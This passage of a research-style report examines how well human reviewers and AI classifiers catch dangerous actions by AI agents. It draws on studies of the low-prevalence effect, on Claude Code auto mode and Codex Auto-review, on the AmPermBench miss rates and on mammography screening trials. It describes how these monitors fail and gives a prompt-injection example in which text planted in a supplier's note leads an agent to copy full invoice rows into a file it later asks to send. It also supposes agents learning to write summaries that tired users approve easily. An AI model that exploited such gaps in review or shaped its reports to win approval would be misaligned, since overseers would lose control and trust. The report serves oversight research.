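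With so many testers, chance could move the overall catch rate by only about two percentage points either way, so the trial's design matters more. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch. They also saw one dangerous prompt per session, far more than most users meet. The trial is therefore good evidence that a catch rate can be very low, but a poor estimate of the rate for a firm's bookkeeper. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and its announcement omits the list of commands and the individual responses.

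The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but he notes that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of a separate test, in which no attack using planted instructions succeeded against auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes an earlier independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The classifier missed significantly more in that test than the 17% Anthropic had reported for ordinary use, particularly because it didn't monitor file edits. Neither criticism gives a reason to think that people do better than the classifier.

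### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

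The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening and 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary on a health management website.

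People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

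Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, making reviewers wait before they can approve would do little good, because people can wait without thinking about the request.

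Rarity affects people's judgement even when they don't have to search for the item, as with a command shown in an approval prompt. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students decided whether single white blood cells were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the experimenters had told them the percentage.

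A majority vote among seven students made this worse, because a majority is usually wrong when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. At the catch rate in Anthropic's trial, a majority of three independent reviewers would stop only about 5% of dangerous commands. Letting any one of the three block a command would raise this to about 35%, but would also refuse almost three times as many harmless commands as a single reviewer, if such refusals are rare. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers made the same mistakes.

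### Too many alarms and too much trust

Reviewers respond to the number of requests as well as to rarity. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how doctors responded to reminders in patient records. The likelihood that a doctor accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. Because the data come from ordinary practice, other differences between patients who trigger many reminders and those who trigger few may explain part of the decline.

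Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka et al., 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. An office agent that presents a payment as routine may have a similar effect on a human reviewer, because its request already suggests an answer.

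These causes call for different remedies. Showing reviewers fewer prompts should reduce alarm fatigue. Making harmful requests a larger share of those prompts should reduce the misses that occur because such requests are rare. Neither change necessarily helps a reviewer who trusts the agent too much.

### The case against relying on reviewers

Approval fatigue occurs when people answer so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both describe it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

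Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tiredness is only part of the problem. An overseer needs sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a mistake. Using automation for long periods weakens all three, they say, so "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

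Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse, though they have not observed it in a deployed agent. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Those summaries then make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because someone using a search engine only judges a result, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan while it is running. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. Their evidence that automation weakens people's skills comes largely from other tasks, such as writing essays with a language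 model, so it is less certain how quickly approving an agent's actions would do the same.

They recommend improving human review rather than abandoning it, through breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. They also want agents to ask only about decisions that need human judgement, which is the aim of a selective escalation policy.

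### Fewer requests with more harm among them

A selective policy changes both the number of requests and the share that are harmful. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful actions out of 10,000, one in 100 requests is harmful if the policy escalates everything. If it escalates only 500 actions, 70 of them are harmful, or about one in seven. If reviewing requests resembles searching for rare targets, reviewers should catch a larger share of the harmful requests they see under the second policy.

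In Anthropic's trial, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up. This gives some reason to doubt that sending reviewers fewer requests is enough. A selective policy would therefore have to help mainly by raising the share of requests that are harmful, which the trial didn't vary.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing this. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that proposed 18 actions during a day of travel. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action themselves. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that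 went beyond the task.

The second group had fewer requests, and 70% of them were overreach, compared with 39% for the group that saw everything. Yet the second group stopped 54% of the overreach, while the other group stopped 60%. That difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that filtering improved people's judgement.

This wasn't an ideal test of the theory, because overreach was already common in the unfiltered group and 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome. In the unfiltered group, 88% of people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A selective policy may still help when it reduces thousands of requests to a few dozen and raises the share that are harmful from 1% to 15%.

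A third group, of 35 people, wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the overreach reached them as approval requests, and they approved 67% of those. This group stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that saw every action. Yan assigned some of its members non-randomly to bring the group closer in size to the others, so the comparison is less reliable. Still, the result suggests that firms can't count on users to write a good escalation policy themselves.

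A higher share of harmful requests could also make reviewers refuse more harmless ones. In the experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, misses fell as cancerous cells became more common, but false alarms rose. An operator who measures only the catch rate would overlook any increase in wrongly refused requests.

### What the prompt shows

A reviewer can't catch a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

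In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the information in the prompt. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it later asks permission to send. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

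Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
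| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but with only 20 people per prompt the difference from the full log could be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two prompts did equally badly, with reviewers approving 7 of 30. The statements were always correct in this test, but in a separate evaluation the software that produces them detected 89.2% of violations, so in real use some prompts would leave out the danger.

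Better prompts take more of the reviewer's time and lead to more wrong refusals, and the wrong refusals matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers behave as they did in this study. With the fullest prompt, they would stop about three more harmful actions than with the short description, but would wrongly refuse about 58 more harmless ones. At €50 of lost work each, as in the earlier example, those refusals would cost about €2,900, or over €900 for each extra harmful action stopped. That is worth spending to stop a harmful €4,800 payment but not to stop a document being misfiled. When harm is this rare, real reviewers would probably refuse fewer harmless actions and miss more harmful ones.

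Catch rates in these experiments range from 13.6% to 75.8%, and the studies differ in their tasks, participants and share of harmful requests. An operator therefore can't use a catch rate from the literature in the formulas for total harm.

### Measuring and raising the catch rate with planted requests

An operator can measure how many harmful requests its reviewers catch by planting some that never run, as Anthropic did. With 100 planted requests, the margin of error on the share caught is at most about ten percentage points. Airports similarly project images of weapons into scans of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed test cases as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or more training, but warn that employers could misuse such monitoring.

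Planted cases may also improve detection by making danger seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and that only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) replicated this result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Scattering such trials among the ordinary ones worked as well as presenting them in a burst.

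In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted cases raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase noticeably, although they had in the earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues. But when all the planted cases contained the same target, people became no better at finding the other. If this applies to approvals, fake payments would make the bookkeeper more alert to forged invoices but not to dangerous deletions.

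Planting cases also takes up reviewers' time. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 planted cases to 250 ordinary ones, so a sixth of the work was artificial. Feedback on cases outside the ordinary workload may have a similar effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, where cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled ones. People missed fewer of these cancerous cells when half the cells in the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were.

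### Showing reviewers a set of options

A system can show a person several plausible options instead of asking for a yes or no, as KnowNo does when a user's instruction to a robot could refer to more than one bowl. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of this approach. People who saw conformal sets, which are larger when the model is less certain, classified cases more accurately than people who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee.

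*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines how much freedom people should have to ignore a prediction set. In an experiment with 2,751 participants, those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also pick an answer outside it. When the set leaves out the correct answer, the restriction harms people who would have chosen that answer on their own. In later work, Straitouri and colleagues used conformal risk control to limit how often this happens.

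In these experiments, reviewers chose a label rather than authorising an action. For a simple approval, the only possible labels are "harmful" and "harmless". If a set contains both, the reviewer learns only that the system is unsure, which they could already infer from the request. Sets could be more useful when the reviewer must choose between several actions. If an invoice arrives with a new account number, the office agent could offer the bookkeeper only the accounts the firm has already verified for that supplier. A bookkeeper who clicks without reading then can't send the money to the new account.

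## Records from deployed coding agents

Two widely used coding agents can now send permission requests to a second model instead of a person. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent called Auto-review, which OpenAI's documentation listed in May 2026 as a setting that users had to switch on.

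### How auto mode decides

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation from November, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules to allow, refuse or ask take effect at once. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any shell command.
2. Reads, and edits to files in the working folder, run without review, apart from changes to a few protected files.
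3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that applied, and can try another way.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick filter that outputs yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

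An operator could instead have a person review the actions that the filter flags but the second stage clears, which would include about 8% of harmless calls. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions they saw, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the miss rate would fall by only about 1.4 percentage points.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for approval. It also leaves out tool results, so that text planted in a file can't reach the classifier. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. Leaving out tool results also removes information the classifier could use. If the office agent proposed a €4,800 payment, the classifier would have the user's request to settle the supplier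 accounts, but it couldn't compare the account number with the one on last month's invoice.

Auto mode asks the user for approval if a rule requires it, if a tool's maker requires the user's consent, or if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Otherwise, the classifier blocks doubtful actions, and the agent decides whether to ask the user about them. Auto mode is therefore mainly a policy for refusing actions, with human approval as a fallback. If nobody is there to answer after repeated blocks, the agent leaves the action undone and continues with the rest of its work.

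### How Auto-review decides

Codex works inside a sandbox, and actions the sandbox permits run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the requests that go to the reviewer include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, certain calls to outside tools, and visits to new websites.

The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. For the supplier payment, this reviewer might see last month's invoice, but it would also read any instructions a forger had planted in it.

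After a refusal, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines it again and may refuse it again.

### What users approve and what they skip

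Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but the 39% doesn't measure how well people notice danger, because a user may reject a plan that solves the wrong problem or uses a method they dislike. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, since the agent just revises it.

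The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users refuse harmful actions. If 1% of prompts were for harmful actions, users would approve about 97% of all prompts whether they refused every harmful action and 2% of the harmless ones, or no harmful actions and 3% of the harmless ones.

Many users had also chosen settings that reduced the number of approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so a person watching those sessions could prevent almost nothing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

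OpenAI's figures come from its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate typical use with 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Ran after the reviewer approved it | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

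Under manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have gone to a person, an escalation rate of 7.2%. With Auto-review, the rate is 0.03%. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in March 2026. This indicates that it seldom overrules people, but if people approve nearly everything, agreeing with them is weak evidence of safety. After more than half of the reviewer's refusals, Codex found what Trębacz and colleagues call an acceptable solution, though they don't explain how they judged that.

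Anthropic's customers report similar savings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so Gusto's refusals could be mostly mistakes.

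Some of these customers still keep people involved where errors would be serious. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a system closer to the escalation policies in the theoretical literature, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode became available.

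### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence about harm in real use comes from sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. All came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

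Harm of at least that severity, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a higher rate in manually approved sessions at every severity level it tested.

This difference doesn't establish that auto mode prevents harm, because both figures are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, for a total of 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, so they may well contain more that looks suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report what triggers a flag or how many sessions in each mode were flagged.

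Users also chose their own mode, which may bias the comparison. Anthropic recommends checking high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. If many users do so, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions contain more dangerous work and could cause more harm even if people review actions better than the classifier. The bias may instead make the classifier look worse if its sessions are longer, since longer sessions have more opportunities for an accident.

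The grading adds further uncertainty. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is. The model also had to rate how explicitly a user had asked for an action, and clicking "approve" on a prompt arguably counts as asking. Anthropic doesn't report how often human graders agreed with the model.

A firm with access to the logs could answer the question by randomly assigning new accounts to one mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions. Enterprise accounts switched to the new default later than individual ones, so they could have served as a comparison group, though this would have been weaker evidence than random assignment. In its October update to the announcement, Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its other apps but did not add such a comparison.

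### Why an independent test found far more misses

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests this with 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete code branches or old files. The user's goal is clear, but the instruction doesn't specify which objects the agent may act on or how much damage it could do. For each task, an answer key lists the permitted targets, and a change to anything else counts as out of scope.

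Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and added Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. The results are far from the companies' own:

| Test | What counted as a dangerous action | Product | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions | Staff refused it, or someone flagged it later | Claude Code | 17% |
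| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic cases | It would send sensitive data out | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases | It went beyond what the user wanted | Codex | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases | Planted instructions led to it | Codex | 0.7% |
| AmPermBench, April | It changed a target outside the answer key | Claude Code | 81.0% |
| AmPermBench, November | It changed a target outside the answer key | Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) |
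| AmPermBench, November | It changed a target outside the answer key | Codex | 93% (78 of 84) |

A small part of the gap arises because auto mode doesn't review file edits in the working folder, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something in the April test. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect and undo them through version control. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the classifier blocked 31.9% of permitted actions.

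The definition of a dangerous action matters much more. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their test broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership.

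Without the rule, the reviewers could hardly tell the two kinds of action apart. Claude Code blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, a difference that could be chance. Codex blocked 7% and 10%. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the missing rule, and submitted the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, rule stated |
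|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the earlier table because the classifier doesn't always make the same decision about the same action. In three rounds with the same 24 actions and classifier model, it missed 13, 10 and 16. With so few actions, the fall from 81% in April to 54% in November isn't good evidence that auto mode improved, especially since the agents and their proposed actions had changed too.

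The companies also aim to block only some out-of-scope actions. OpenAI designed Auto-review to block serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes approved an action it had rated as poorly authorised because the likely damage seemed limited. AmPermBench counts these approvals as misses, but whether a user would agree depends on, for example, whose file the agent deleted.

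Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions that Anthropic selected because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, although *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes it as a rate on production traffic. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are probably also harder for a classifier to recognise.

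The two kinds of test nevertheless point to the same weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. More capable models didn't solve this in the November test. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With that model, it also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

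The user often knows something the reviewer doesn't, such as whose files are meant. This missing information is a better reason to ask than a high risk score, and asking early seems to work best. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules stated from the start, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The stated rules came from the answer key, so they were always complete, unlike a busy user's answers.

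Reviewers may also need the tool results that Anthropic withholds. A command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, and the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Across ten versions of a standard reviewer, all given the rules, the miss rate for such commands was 60% without tool results and 4% with them. But Anthropic found that adding tool results and the agent's messages made its classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Attackers also plant instructions in tool results.

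Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks of that kind, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against its latest models was still just 0.09%, so the result is almost entirely due to the models' own resistance, and the test is weak evidence about the classifier. Against Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The attackers had tuned their methods on an older Anthropic model.

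Independent researchers have few ways to check any of this for auto mode. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, notes that Anthropic hasn't released the source code, so outsiders can measure auto mode only from within Claude Code. Yang and colleagues tested the classifier that Claude Code calls from the user's machine. Anthropic has been moving reviews to its own servers, so those results may not apply to all current sessions.

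### What a statistical guarantee would require

In the documents explaining these products, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a risk target, describes a calibration set or gives a bound on harm. Both companies warn that their reviewers are not a guarantee. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, operators describe trusted systems and forbidden actions in ordinary sentences, which the classifier interprets. Yang and colleagues mention that Claude Code also sets numerical approval thresholds for its classifier model, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them.

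The published tests can't fill the gap. Anthropic's 10,000 internal tool calls would be enough for a fairly strict bound if someone had labelled each one for harm, but the company used them to count false blocks. Its 52 dangerous actions could in principle support a 5% limit on the average share of such actions that run unreviewed, but conformal risk control would then require a threshold that lets at most one of the 52 through. The quick filter misses 6.6% of dangerous actions, so the threshold would have to be stricter and would probably stop more than 8.5% of harmless calls. Even then, the limit would apply only to future actions that resemble those 52.

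To certify an executed-harm rate, either company would need more complete records:

| What to log | Why the bound needs it |
|---|---|
| Every proposed action, including edits and sandboxed commands that skip review | The rate is a share of all proposed actions, and unreviewed ones can do harm |
| A numerical risk score from before the action ran | A yes-or-no verdict leaves no threshold to adjust |
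| Whether a rule, a model or a person decided, and what the agent did next | Harm that people approved is separate from harm that ran unreviewed |
| A harm label for a random sample of executed actions, under a written definition | Complaints and flags reveal only the harm that someone noticed |
| The session and the user | Actions in one session often fail together, so they aren't independent cases |
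| The versions of the agent, the reviewer and the rules | Cases from an older version may not represent the next action |

Labels for approved actions are the hardest to get. Claude Code lists refused actions for the user and lets a firm's own software record them, and Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's machine. Trębacz and colleagues monitor approval rates, delays, user overrides and frequently flagged commands. None of these records shows whether an approved action did harm. Anthropic's graded sessions come closer to showing this, but a calibration set would need a random sample of all sessions. Sessions from accounts that share their data may also differ from those at a bank or a hospital.

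A firm that runs the office agent could collect such records itself, and its own logs would represent its invoices and payment tools better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Until it had enough records, it could use a fixed rule that sends every payment to a person for approval. Auto mode applies such a rule before the classifier runs.

Frequent updates would shorten the time that any calibration set stays valid. Claude Code went from version 2.1.205 in July 2026 to 2.1.311 in the November test, and its default classifier model has changed since launch. OpenAI revised a review check for its coding agents in October after two internal tasks exposed weaknesses in its monitoring, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

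## Records from medical image triage

Logs from coding agents rarely show which approved actions did harm, but breast cancer screening leaves much better records. Software gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score, which can determine how many radiologists read the image. Doctors diagnose many missed cancers, known as interval cancers, before the next screening round, so researchers can count mistakes that nobody suspected at the time.

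A mammogram corresponds to the proposed action in an escalation policy, and a missed cancer corresponds to the harm. But screening starts with more human review. In much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, so the software usually decides when one reader is enough rather than when to add a person.

### A randomised trial of routing by score

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for high-scoring mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

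The researchers set a safety limit in advance. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI group had to stay above three detected cancers per 1,000 women, while the programme's usual rate was five. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The table combines later figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

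| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in eight still had two readers.

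The trial mainly tested whether AI would make interval cancers more common, and the researchers had decided to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, but doesn't establish a decrease.

The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. By these rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused illness. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The trial also tested the routing rule and the reading aids together, so the extra detections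 may come from the marks on the images rather than from the routing rule.

For an agent's operator, the most useful feature of MASAI is that it measures total harm. It counts an interval cancer as a miss whether the software scored it too low or a radiologist overlooked it. Because there were fewer than two interval cancers per 1,000 women, 106,000 women were barely enough to compare two policies to within 20%. An operator whose agent does harm about as rarely would need a similar number of actions with known outcomes.

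The result also comes from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that go to a single reader. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%.

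Moving software to new sites can make its old threshold unsuitable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it influence care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the data differed from earlier data.

### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

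*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist and flagged the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". Radiologists first read these flagged images unaided. If they judged the images unsuspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

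This warning appeared in 2,233 examinations in the AI group of 260,739 women. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 warnings. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have caught some.

The developers had set both thresholds using past German mammograms, aiming to tag an average of 60% as normal and to flag 1.5%. These targets fix the workload but not the rate of missed cancers, so the thresholds do not guarantee any limit on harm.

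PRAIM was observational, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. They could see the normal tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting examinations according to the tag and the radiologists involved:

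| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled for more tests, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The bias was real and needed some correction, but the correction more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. It also can't adjust for reasons to switch programs that the tag doesn't capture, such as an image that looked suspicious at first glance. As a check, the researchers analysed a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to +11.6%), so a bias of more than half the reported gain remains possible.

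The normal tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Among tagged examinations, they found one cancer in about 7,700 when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software, and one in about 4,300 when neither did. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so chance or the radiologists' choice of program could also explain the difference.

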